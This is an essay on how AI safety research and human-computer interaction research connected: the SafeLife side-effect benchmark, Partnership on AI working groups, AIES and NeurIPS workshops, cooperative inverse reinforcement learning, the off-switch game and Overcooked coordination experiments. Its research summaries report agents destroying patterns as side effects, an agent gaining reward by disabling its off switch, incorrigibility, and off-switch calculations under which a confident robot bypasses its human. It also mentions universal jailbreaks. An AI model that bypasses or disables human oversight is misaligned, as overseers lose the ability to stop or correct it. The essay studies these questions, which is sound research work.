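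They then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, and scored them on 100 fixed levels of each type, playing every level ten times. The agents had no incentive to avoid side effects. On boards that would otherwise have stayed still, those building patterns completed 48% of the task on average and caused 35% of the maximum possible damage to green cells. Some had found that the simplest way to make room for a new pattern was to destroy the green one already there. Side effects fell a little early in training, while the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, and then stopped falling even as performance improved.

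The agent then received a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from goal squares and the agent itself. On the still boards, a moderate penalty lowered damage from the pattern-building agents to 21%, but it also lowered completion to 42%. The strongest penalty lowered damage to 13%, but the agents completed only 27% of the task and usually wandered until the 1,000-step limit. Removing patterns was easier, and the moderate penalty cut damage there from 27% to 19% while completion fell from 76% to 70%.

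On boards with spawners, the same penalty did harm, because an agent that tries to keep everything as it was can end up interfering with things that change on their own. New yellow cells counted as changes, so agents had a reason to stop them from appearing. In one set of levels, a small penalty raised the measured disturbance to yellow patterns from 9%, about what chance alone produces, to 91%. In a simple task of walking to the exit, agents went from completing 64% of levels to under 7%, and they did just as much damage to green patterns as before.

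Wainwright and Eckersley had expected the penalty to fail in changing environments. They chose it because it was easy to compute, and they offered the benchmark as a way to measure better methods. The results are useful for that purpose but provide little evidence about what a household robot would do. The size of the effects also varied widely between levels.

### Whether anyone studied people

Seven people tried early versions of SafeLife and gave feedback, according to the paper's acknowledgements, but the paper contains no experiment with human participants. The seven included Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who had been on the technical panel at Asilomar; the alignment researchers Rohin Shah, Alex Turner and Dylan Hadfield-Menell; and the video game designer Jonathan Blow.

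Wainwright and Eckersley wanted a measure of side effects that "aligns with human intuition", and they chose the earth mover distance by reasoning about what the measure should reward. An HCI researcher would probably have shown people two finished boards and asked which agent had done more damage, a study that would have been easy to run. If most people had disagreed with the ranking by earth mover distance, the benchmark would have been focusing researchers on the wrong damage.

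Ten months later, people had a slightly larger role. Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, of October 2020, invited researchers to compete on the benchmark and let people measure their own safety by playing the levels. The human scores were hard for AI to beat, but the announcement doesn't say who played or how many. The players did the agent's job, whereas human-factors researchers usually study the person working alongside the machine. They would want to know, for example, how soon a supervisor would notice that an agent was wrecking the green patterns and whether the supervisor would step in.

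The safety programme's other work mostly concerned how institutions behave. Partnership on AI's programme page, *Safety Critical AI*, lists a 2021 white paper with six recommendations on how researchers should anticipate harm before they publish. *Nature Machine Intelligence* endorsed the recommendations in an editorial, and Meta cited the paper when it released its language model OPT-175B in 2022. The programme also supported the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, which collects reports of AI failures. These reports can cover operators' mistakes as well as software failures, so human-factors researchers might find plenty of material there, although collecting reports does not amount to studying operators.

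The workstream "Explainable AI in Practice", listed on the same page, comes closest to the charter's promise. The Partnership filed explanations, a long-standing HCI interest, under safety. But none of the three products the programme presents as its achievements (SafeLife, the publication norms and the incident database) includes a study of how people work with or supervise an AI system.

### Thirty-six questions about collaboration

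The collaboration group's main work, *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies*, came out in September 2019, three months before SafeLife. It consists of 36 questions about any situation in which people and an AI system work together. The questions cover the collaboration itself, its setting, the AI system and the people involved. Some are factual, such as whether the AI changes after release, while others require judgement, such as whether the person and the AI trust each other. Group members and Partnership staff then answered all 36 for seven kinds of system.

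Question 7 is "Are the human and the AI system's goals aligned?" This is more or less the founding question of alignment research, but the seven writers dealt with it in a line or less.

| Case | Writer | Answer to question 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | Claire Leibowicz, Partnership on AI | Yes: "The AI system is hoping to help the user", who hopes for help |
| Mental health chatbots | Yoonsuck Choe, Samsung | Yes |
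| Tutoring systems | Amber Story, American Psychological Association | "I'm not sure what the AI's goals would be" |
| Communication aids for people with motor neuron disease | Lama Nachman, Intel | Yes |
| Drawing tools | Philipp Michel, University of Tokyo | Yes |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | Bendert Zevenbergen, Princeton | Yes, both aim to detect anomalies in bodies |
| Self-driving cars | In Kwon Choi, Samsung | Yes, if safety is ensured, which is "a large contingency" |

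An alignment researcher would have asked what the virtual assistant's developers had trained it to maximise. Leibowicz described what a user wants from the device and what the device appears to be for, but neither description shows what measure the developers used. If a company rewarded an assistant for purchases or minutes of use, the assistant could score very well while giving users less help than they wanted. The researcher would then have looked for cases where what the developers rewarded differed from what users wanted. Leibowicz's answers include a possible example, the controversy over Siri's failure to direct users to abortion clinics, but she listed it under consequences.

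The MRI case shows the gap more clearly. The doctor's goal is to detect anomalies, while the system Zevenbergen described fills in missing data so that a quick scan looks as good as a slow one. He warned that it might miss something critical for the diagnosis. A network that scored well on resemblance alone could smooth away a small tumour. In Leike and colleagues' terms, Zevenbergen had described R\*, what people really want, and answered as though it were also R, the reward the system is given.

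Nachman came closest to describing an alignment problem, although she answered yes. Her team was designing an aid that listens to a conversation and suggests whole sentences, because typing each letter by eye movement is very slow. A user in a hurry might accept a sentence that isn't quite what they meant. If the system learned from that choice, it would keep offering similar sentences and gradually narrow what the person could say. Nachman proposed letting the user flag a poor suggestion right away and having the system ask about it later, when there was time. Researchers who train systems on human choices face the same difficulty, since a choice made under pressure is a poor guide to what somebody wants.

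Question 11 was about how much agency the person has. Leibowicz answered that the user of a virtual assistant has full agency because they can shut it off or get rid of it. Choe gave the same answer for chatbots and added, "but isn't this always the case?" For a phone app in 2019 he was surely right. But two years earlier, Leike and colleagues had built a gridworld in which an agent could earn more reward by disabling its off switch. Someone who knew that work would have wanted a follow-up question on whether the system gains anything by staying on.

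The group can fairly say that it meant the questions as "provocations" for designers and policymakers, not as tests of AI systems. It expected people to disagree about the answers and left room for writers to hedge. "Hoping to help" is also a natural shorthand, and the products in the case studies were unlikely to resist their owners. But question 7 didn't make most of the people who answered it think harder, as a provocation should. Story, the psychologists' representative, gave the most useful reply, because not knowing a system's goals is a good reason to find out what they are.

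### The review of trust

The group's other product, also from September 2019, was Partnership on AI's *Key Insights from a Multidisciplinary Review of Trust Literature* (2019). Members submitted articles they thought relevant, and a smaller team selected 78. Two people then labelled each article with one or more of four aims, which were to understand trust, promote it, describe what is trusted and trace the effects of trust. They labelled 61 articles as aiming to understand trust, 50 as aiming to promote it and only 13 as tracing its effects.

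The team's main criticism was that most of the articles assumed that trust in AI is good and that more of it is better. Many also assumed that explaining a system leads people to trust it, and that trusting it leads them to use it. The team doubted both assumptions, because simplified explanations had not generally been shown to help and people often use technology they don't trust. They thought a better aim was for people to judge for themselves which systems deserve their trust, for which purposes and in what circumstances. They also found little on trust in the institutions behind AI, although users without technical knowledge may have nothing else to base their judgment on.

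The collection is limited as a survey because members sent in articles they happened to know, many of which dated from before AI's social effects had become a major subject of research. The two labellers also chose the same main theme for only 48% of the articles. The criticism of the literature doesn't depend on those labels, however, and it gained some support from the beer-review experiment, published the following year, in which explanations led people to accept the AI's mistakes.

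It also matters for safety, because someone who supervises a machine needs to distrust it at the right moments, and too much trust makes the supervision worthless. The reviewers noted that a few articles warned about overtrust. They could have suggested this to the safety group as a research question, particularly since that group had promised to look at human factors.

### Few links between the groups

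The published work contains no evidence of such an exchange. The SafeLife paper names ten people, including its two writers and everyone they thank. The framework and the trust review together name fifteen people as contributors, project members or co-chairs. Nobody is on both lists, though full membership lists might show some overlap. Eckersley, as director of research, must have known roughly what the collaboration group was doing, but his paper shows no sign of it.

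The citations follow the same pattern. The trust review refers readers to the framework, its sister project. The SafeLife paper came out later but mentions neither, and most of its references are to machine learning research. It cites two papers that Anca Dragan co-wrote, one of them on whether robots should be obedient, but only as examples of small, hand-made test worlds. The framework's case study on self-driving cars briefly mentions fatal crashes involving partly automated cars and calls safe AI and robust collaboration crucial, but it doesn't refer to the safety group, whose remit included transport.

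Wainwright and Eckersley had a connection to AI ethics. They thanked Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies accountability and bias in AI, for comments on a draft. The announcement also presented SafeLife as part of a wider plan for benchmarks on safety, fairness and other ethical aims. In April 2020 the Partnership on AI published Jonathan Stray's post "Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics". The title puts the alignment question in terms a product team would use, and it combines the two vocabularies more clearly than anything else the Partnership published in those years.

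SafeLife's users were mainly researchers in its own field, who were already working on side effects in reinforcement learning. HCI researchers took up the term "side effects" only later. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife to test an agent that tries to preserve its ability to pursue a second, unrelated goal, on the theory that such an agent will cause fewer side effects. The same experiment appears in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), so the two count as one use. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained a separate "safety agent" on SafeLife's record of side effects, to guide other agents across different tasks. Judged by use, SafeLife was a success for a benchmark from a small non-profit.

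It is harder to find anyone who used the 36 questions. Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline for its tenth anniversary, lists the framework among the milestones of 2019 and omits SafeLife. For several other products, the Partnership names an organisation that adopted or cited them, such as Google DeepMind for its advice on hiring data workers, but it names none for the framework. Developers may have used the questions privately, as the group intended, and such use rarely leaves a public record.

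### Access Now's resignation

On 13 October 2020, the digital rights organisation Access Now announced that it was leaving the Partnership after about a year. It had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" there, and it didn't think the Partnership had changed how member companies behaved or persuaded them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also favoured human rights assessments and outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, while other members preferred to manage risks. It wrote that because members could not agree, the resulting publications were of little use to it.

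Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. VentureBeat also noted that the Partnership published its members' names but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a policy paper. The Partnership got much of its money from corporate members' dues and the rest from grants and donations.

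The letter is about corporate influence and human rights. It doesn't mention safety research or HCI, so it isn't evidence of a gap between them. It is relevant to the working groups as a more general example of how members of a multi-stakeholder body can have plenty of friendly contact without anyone changing their work. Access Now said it had enjoyed the meetings and learned from them, but concluded that they had changed too little.

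### The division in 2026

The Partnership no longer uses the two original names, but it still treats the subjects as separate areas of work. In 2026, the menu on Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page lists both "AI Safety" and "AI & Human Connection". The page itself has only the two posts from 2019 and 2020. In the anniversary timeline, the Partnership reports a workshop on AI and human connection in 2026 and gives human connection and well-being a prominent place in its strategy for 2027 to 2031. Its recent safety work includes a 2025 publication on detecting failures in AI agents as they happen. That subject would suit both areas, since somebody has to respond when a failure is detected.

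## Conferences and workshops open to both communities

Researchers from either community can submit papers to a conference with an open call, whereas the Partnership on AI's working groups drew on its member organisations. In 2018 AAAI and the ACM started one such conference, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which covered topics relevant to both communities. Between 2017 and 2023 researchers also ran workshops on alignment, safety and human-centered AI at NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference.

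### The first AI, Ethics, and Society conference

AIES first met in New Orleans on 1–3 February 2018. Its call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed twelve topics. Three of them ("Value alignment", "Controlling AI" and "Human-level AI") suited people who worried about advanced systems. The topic closest to HCI was "Trust and explanations in AI systems". Human-AI interaction was not a topic, and the organisers invited psychology and sociology by name but not HCI. The *Call for Papers* for the second conference, in 2019, widened the alignment topic to "Value alignment and AI safety".

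Some journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings, so the organisers let authors print a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper. Researchers could do the same with a study they had already published at another conference. HCI researchers, who publish much of their work at CHI, could therefore show a finished experiment to a new audience with little extra work.

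*The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), the AIES programme guide, lists six sponsors. Two were the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce risks to civilisation as a whole. The others were DeepMind's ethics unit, IBM Research, the consultancy PwC and Tulane University. The Partnership on AI paid for the best paper award. The ACM also runs CHI, but it helped to organise AIES through its special interest group on AI. The four programme chairs covered AI, law, philosophy and jobs, and Francesca Rossi was the chair for AI. Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Victoria Krakovna were among the 44 members of the programme committee.

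### Who shared a session

Each session had four ten-minute talks, then a twenty-minute panel with all four papers' authors. Researchers with papers in the same session therefore had at least a short public conversation.

The value alignment session, chaired by the economist Jason Furman, included both an alignment paper and work close to human-robot interaction. Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" is about how a robot could fail to accept correction even in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which the robot works out what a person wants while helping them. Collin Johnson and Benjamin Kuipers presented a robot that learns social norms for moving around people. Of the other two papers, one was about choosing norms to fit moral values and the other was about combining preferences with ethical principles.

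The organisers put most of the work on people's attitudes to AI under philosophy. "When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?" was in a session on ethics and policy, alongside a proposal for regulating self-driving cars. "Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI" was in the machine ethics session. Another paper in that session had "value alignment" in its title, though the rest of the title was about the rights of service robots. On a generous reading, two of the eight paper sessions included both value alignment and research on how people deal with machines.

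One of the two papers that shared the best paper award combined both interests. In it, Rahul Iyer and colleagues described a way to visualize the internal states of a deep reinforcement learning system so that a user could understand why it acted as it did. Alignment researchers were studying the same kind of system, but the paper appeared in the session on transparency and social good, with work on gang crime and on news posts that people with different views agree about.

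The poster sessions mixed the subjects more freely. Carey's poster and the one on when people want AI to decide were in the same group of twenty on the first morning. That afternoon, twenty students chosen from 65 applicants showed their posters. One of them, Gagan Bansal, who later led the beer-review study, presented work on explanations in the form of a dialogue. Others covered people's overtrust of robots in high-risk situations and the design of human oversight for autonomous weapons, which both bear directly on whether a person can stop a machine in time. The guide doesn't show who talked at which poster.

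AIES may have had little HCI because researchers on human-AI collaboration had a more obvious place to send their papers. AAAI's own annual conference took place in the same hotel that week and listed "Emerging Topic: Human-AI Collaboration" as a separate part of its programme.

### One volume, separate reviewers

The four programme chairs edited the accepted papers into a single volume, which the computer science bibliography dblp records in *AIES 2018* (2018). A reader who opened it for a paper on alignment could also find one on trust, and a search of the ACM's digital library could return both. This is a benefit of an open call, since the two literatures otherwise appeared mostly in different places.

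The call could not ensure that either community assessed the other's work. The organisers promised a programme committee with experts in all the relevant areas, "to ensure appropriate review". That is fair to authors, but it probably meant that alignment specialists reviewed the alignment papers and people used to experiments reviewed the studies of trust. Reviewers would then not have to learn the other community's methods well enough to criticise them, and authors would not have to cite the other community's papers in the same volume.

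The conference's invited talks had the same weakness as a form of contact, although two were relevant to alignment. Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad described the Moral Machine, an online game in which three million people had made 40 million choices about dilemmas facing self-driving cars. These choices are data on human preferences, but the players judged imaginary cases and did not drive or supervise anything. In "Beyond Value Alignment", the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that good values may not settle everyday judgement calls, such as where in its lane a car should drive, because good values can conflict. Either talk could have given listeners from both communities a research question, but attending did not commit anyone to pursuing it.

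### Drafting "Ethically Aligned Design"

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, ran the largest drafting effort of these years. Participants had to agree on a text, which is more demanding than giving a talk. John Havens directed the initiative, which covered the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems and produced successive versions of "Ethically Aligned Design" between 2016 and 2019. One committee worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Others worked on design methods and building values into machines.

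The same document therefore covered both communities' subjects, though separate groups handled them, as at the Partnership on AI. This contact is limited in the same way as contact through a conference volume, because committees can publish together without using each other's arguments.

The initiative also proposed technical standards, and by early 2018 it had thirteen approved working groups for them. A standard is more likely to change practice than a conference paper, since companies can build it into contracts and product checks. Havens moderated a panel on the subject at AIES. ACM SIGAI reported that a joint committee of the IEEE and the ACM had designed the panel. According to the panel's description, product standards had traditionally dealt with ordinary product safety and with making devices work together, and ethics was new to them.

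The panellists were mainly specialists in standards. Simson Garfinkel, who represented the ACM's policy council, listed usability, an HCI subject, among his research interests. No panellist's biography in the guide mentions alignment or the control of advanced AI.

### Alignment and human-centered AI at NeurIPS

Workshops at NeurIPS are smaller than AIES and last a day, and their organisers choose the theme and the invited speakers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and three colleagues ran one on alignment on 9 December 2017. In NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, they set out three challenges:

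- learning complex rewards that reflect what people prefer
- engineering systems that stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions or under attack
- coping with limited rationality and incomplete information, in AI systems and in their users

The last of these included "learning from users who sometimes make mistakes", which brings the workshop close to HCI. The organisers wanted systems that could allow for people's mistakes, but their description doesn't mention that a better interface might prevent some of them.

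Several talks treated people as a source of information for a machine. NeurIPS lists a talk by Satinder Singh on how an agent should ask questions about side effects. *Learning Reward Functions* (Leike, 2017) and *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment* (Evans, 2017) dealt with goals and judgements that a system might learn from people. An attendee's report, the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), was optimistic about the conference as a whole, describing near-term AI safety as mainstream and long-term safety as "slowly going mainstream". The attendee counted Kate Crawford's keynote on fairness as near-term safety and the alignment workshop as long-term.

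On 13 December 2021, eight researchers held a NeurIPS workshop on human-centered AI. NeurIPS's *Human Centered AI* describes its aim as bringing together people "from the NeurIPS and HCI communities" to work on systems that amplify human abilities and preserve human control. Of the NeurIPS workshops discussed here, only this one and its 2022 successor invited the HCI community by name.

### Two workshops on one day

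The second human-centered workshop and a workshop on machine learning safety both took place online on 9 December 2022. The human-centered workshop ran from 5 a.m. to noon Pacific time and the safety workshop from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m., so they overlapped for five hours. At 7:25, a talk called "Beyond Safety" began at the human-centered workshop while Sharon Li was halfway through a talk on distributional shift at the safety workshop. People could watch recordings of both workshops later but couldn't join the discussion.

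The programmes for the human-centered workshop (NeurIPS, 2022) and NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* have no organisers or invited speakers in common. The first lists seven organisers and six keynote speakers, and the second lists five organisers and six invited speakers. No listed panel-talk author from the human-centered workshop is among the safety workshop's organisers or invited speakers either.

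With lists this short, an overlap of zero could be chance. A comparison with other workshops at the same conference makes it more informative.

| Workshop | People compared | Also on the 2022 safety list |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, 2017 | 5 organisers | David Krueger, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Human-Centered AI, 2021 | 8 organisers | None |
| Human-Centered AI, 2022 | 7 organisers, 6 keynote speakers | None |
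| Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, 2023 | 12 organisers, 6 invited speakers, 5 people on a panel | David Bau, Samuel Bowman, David Krueger |

The human-centered workshops had regulars too, since four of the seven organisers in 2022 had also organised the one in 2021. The count leaves out poster authors, at least one of whom crossed between the workshops. Nigel Shadbolt co-wrote a poster at each workshop, one on when to trust an AI's explanations and the other on coping with shifts in data. Neither abstract connects the two subjects.

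Some posters would have suited the other workshop at least as well. Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati presented one on value alignment at the human-centered workshop. They argued that most proposed solutions "tend to sideline the human" or make unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with a system. They instead restated the alignment problem using a framework first developed for explaining AI decisions to people. Their poster is the clearest example from any of these events of work that builds on both literatures. Kambhampati was well placed to do this because he had served on the steering committee of AIES.

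Two other posters at the human-centered workshop dealt with human oversight. Deborah Morgan and colleagues pointed out that discussions of a "human in the loop" usually imagine one person, while in public services such as child welfare a hierarchy of staff often makes the decision, and they asked how such a team could oversee an AI system. Helena Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues studied how to help programmers find errors in code suggested by AI. In an experiment with 30 participants, they compared highlighting the pieces of code to which the model had assigned a low probability with highlighting the pieces that people were likely to edit. Participants finished faster with the second kind of highlighting and strongly preferred it, though the study was small and finishing faster does not mean that they caught every bug.

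In their own description, the safety organisers had called for more research on oversight. They divided their subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which included using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks and to help public servants make decisions. They addressed the invitation to "machine learning communities" and offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained how the work related to existential risk from AI. An HCI researcher who had studied code highlighting had little reason to think the invitation was meant for them.

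Research presented at the safety workshop also involved human participants. Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Elizabeth Barnes surveyed about 1,000 workers in the United States about how society should settle moral disagreements. Respondents disagreed sharply on questions such as abortion, but they generally favoured deciding policy through some form of reflection, such as democracy or a debate between well-intentioned experts. They still favoured it when told that the process had reached the opposite of their own view. The researchers then ran a second survey to look for conditions in which this support would fail, and it weakened when, for example, people with opposing beliefs made the decision. The researchers wanted to know what an AI system should be aligned with, so they asked about people's opinions and did not observe anyone using a system.

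The Partnership on AI had supported the AI Incident Database as part of its safety programme. At the human-centered workshop, Sean McGregor and two colleagues presented a poster on indexing the database's growing backlog of reports, and McGregor also gave a panel talk on ways for people to take part in AI. The label "safety" evidently did not determine which of the two audiences a project's researchers would seek.

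These workshops left a smaller published record than AIES did. The organisers of the human-centered workshop at NeurIPS asked for position papers of one or two pages, which the workshop's own committee would review. People who wrote the best papers could join a panel with the invited speakers. The organisers promised to put up a public website because NeurIPS does not publish workshop papers in its proceedings.

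### Safety and ethics on one programme

*Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, brought together a more mixed group of people. Its organisers listed fairness, accountability and transparency alongside safety as aims. The organisers included Krueger and Bowman, who had both spoken at the safety workshop, and Su Lin Blodgett, who studies the social harms of language technology.

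The invited talks had a similar range. Deborah Raji spoke about assessing real-world harms, and Andy Zou about "universal jailbreaks", inputs meant to get round the safeguards of many language models. Diyi Yang questioned how well language models handle culture, and Owain Evans, who had spoken at the alignment workshop six years earlier, asked whether they can reason without writing out their steps. The mixed organising team seems to have broadened the programme more than an open call alone could have, since organisers choose whom to invite.

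This workshop mostly combined AI ethics and AI safety. The organisers also asked for papers from "philosophy, law, and policy", but did not name HCI. None of the thirteen organisers and keynote speakers from the 2022 human-centered workshop helped lead this one. The workshop is good evidence that ethics and safety researchers could share a programme by 2023, but much weaker evidence about HCI researchers.

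### The CHI 2020 panel on human-AI collaboration

HCI researchers discussed working with AI at their own conference too. For CHI 2020, Wang, Churchill and colleagues proposed a panel on human-AI collaboration. Anyone could attend a session like this, but the proposers chose the speakers. The published proposal names Dakuo Wang, Elizabeth Churchill, Pattie Maes, Xiangmin Fan, Ben Shneiderman, Yuanchun Shi and Qianying Wang. Their abstract described them as HCI experts from universities and companies in the United States and China. None of them organised the 2017 alignment workshop or is listed as an organiser or speaker at the 2022 safety workshop.

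The proposers distinguished collaboration from mere interaction, arguing that people who collaborate understand each other's goals, manage tasks together and track shared progress. They wanted to bring research on cooperative work into algorithm design from the start, and they asked what it would take for people to trust the resulting systems. Mutual understanding of goals, like question 7 of the Partnership on AI's framework, would have been a natural subject for an alignment researcher to speak about.

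In *Designing AI to work with or for people*, a follow-up for CHI 2021, Wang, Maes and colleagues asked whether designers should think of AI as a "supertool" that people operate or as a collaborator. Five of the six panellists had been on the 2020 list, and the sixth, Xiangshi Ren of Kochi University of Technology, was also an HCI researcher.

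## Experiments on machines that coordinate with people

A machine that shares a task with a person has to predict what the person will do, and it helps if the person can predict the machine too. Researchers in human-robot interaction, a field close to HCI, had worked on both problems for years. Alignment researchers were interested because a machine might learn what people want by working with them, even if designers can't write it down exactly.

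At Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the same people worked on human-centered AI and AI safety. Anca Dragan came from human-robot interaction, where in 2013 she and Siddhartha Srinivasa had published a method for finding the movement that best shows an onlooker what a robot intends. The robot uses a model of the onlooker to choose the motion from which that person would most likely guess its goal. In 2016, Dragan and her Berkeley colleagues worked on the reverse situation, in which a robot guesses a person's goal from what the person shows it.

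### A game in which only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as a route to alignment. In that technique, a program watches a person act, assumes that they are acting well, and works out which reward function would explain their behavior. The first flaw is that a robot that watches a person fetch coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of increasing the human's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it practice, even if the first few cups were undrinkable.

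Their alternative is a game with two players, a "human" and a "robot":

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a value of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants.
2. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
3. Both players see the current situation, and each chooses an action.
4. Both earn the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ. The robot can't observe how large it is.
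5. The situation changes, each player having seen what the other did, and they choose again.

Because both players share one reward function, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

In one example from the paper, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so that the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this would conclude only that θ was above 0.5. If it had started out treating every value of θ as equally likely, it would then make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. The human could instead make one of each, worth 1.00. If the robot took this to mean that the human had almost no preference, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. This choice loses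 0.02 on the human's move and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert behaviour is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects an expert. They concluded that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate better. They supported this prediction about people with a computer simulation of a robot finding its way around a grid, in which an algorithm supplied the human's demonstrations. The robot learned little from the expert route beyond the location of the most rewarding spot. The instructive route also passed through a second good spot, so the robot got a better picture of the rewards. Finding out whether people really teach like this would take an experiment with users.

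The theory also describes the best the two players could do if they could agree on a strategy before the human learned θ. In the paperclip example, the robot has to know what "one of each" means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a real system would have to work without such an agreement.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same group, made larger versions of the game solvable and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In its solutions, the human still taught the robot, and the robot got more reward by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. Ryan Carey's paper at the first AIES conference was also about this kind of game.

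### The off switch

A robot that is unsure what people want may also have a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 Berkeley paper, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when it would gain by doing so. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work. Leike and colleagues later used a gridworld to test whether a trained agent would leave its off switch alone.

The robot moves first and has three options:

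- It can act at once, bypassing the human (by disabling the switch, for example).
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. The human then allows the action or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot chooses whatever it expects to be worth most to the human. In an invented example, the proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, the same as switching off. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human misjudges 20% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 15 = 3.6. If the human errs half the time, waiting is worth 0.

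A more confident robot has less reason to wait. In the last column below, the two possible outcomes are the same, but the good one is 90% likely.

| Robot's choice | Value if the good outcome is 60% likely | Value if the good outcome is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 7.5 |
| Wait, human never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Wait, human errs 20% of the time | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Wait, human errs 50% of the time | 0 | 3.75 |

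The confident robot does better to bypass the human once the human errs more than one time in seven. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They also proved that a robot that is certain what the human wants has reason to wait only if the human never errs. As an example of a robot that shouldn't wait, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

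Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error with a formula. If an action is worth U to the human, the probability that the human allows it is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)). The human is almost always right when β is close to zero and is guessing when β is very large. With β at 10, the human would wrongly stop the +10 action about 27% of the time and wrongly allow the −15 action about 18% of the time, so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. They treated β as a free parameter, plotting results for a range of values without measuring it in anybody, and called real human decision making "complex and hard to model".

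HCI researchers measure this kind of error, and their results suggest that the formula omits an important factor. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, people's mistakes depended on what was on the screen, which the value of the outcome doesn't capture. The game also gives interface design a role in alignment that neither community seems to have claimed at the time. If a clearer display cut the human's errors from 20% to 10%, waiting would be worth 7.95 to the confident robot, compared with 7.5 for acting at once, so the robot would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

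In the off-switch game, a person who overtrusts the robot and approves everything gives it no information, so waiting for approval is worth exactly as much as acting. The robot benefits from waiting only if the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the decision is effectively random, being switched off gives the robot no information about the action.

Designers also cannot solve the problem simply by making robots very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, and that the loss grew with the number of available actions. They also pointed out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)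 recast the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which chance first picks the action's value and only the human knows it.

### Berkeley's cooking game

The work described so far modeled the human with equations. Carroll, Shah and colleagues, again including Dragan, recruited real people for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Programs trained by self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing with copies of itself, had done impressively against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. The researchers wanted to know whether self-play also produces good partners.

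They argued that competition is more forgiving. A program that expects perfect play from its opponent loses nothing when the opponent blunders. In their example, it expects 3 points from a move and gets 7. In a shared task, it chooses the option that brings 8 points if both players do their part, and gets 1 when the human doesn't. Programs that train together may also develop private codes. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, some had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

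To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, and each soup earns the team 20 points. The game has five kitchens. In a cramped one the cooks bump into each other, in a ring-shaped one they have to agree on a direction, and in another neither can make soup alone.

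The experimenters compared three kinds of agent. One learned by self-play, and another learned in a population of three agents trained together. For the third, they recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They trained a program to imitate these players, then trained an agent with the imitator as its partner. A second imitator, trained on recordings they had held back, stood in for a human in the first round of tests. The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with this stand-in. The agent trained with an imitator did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

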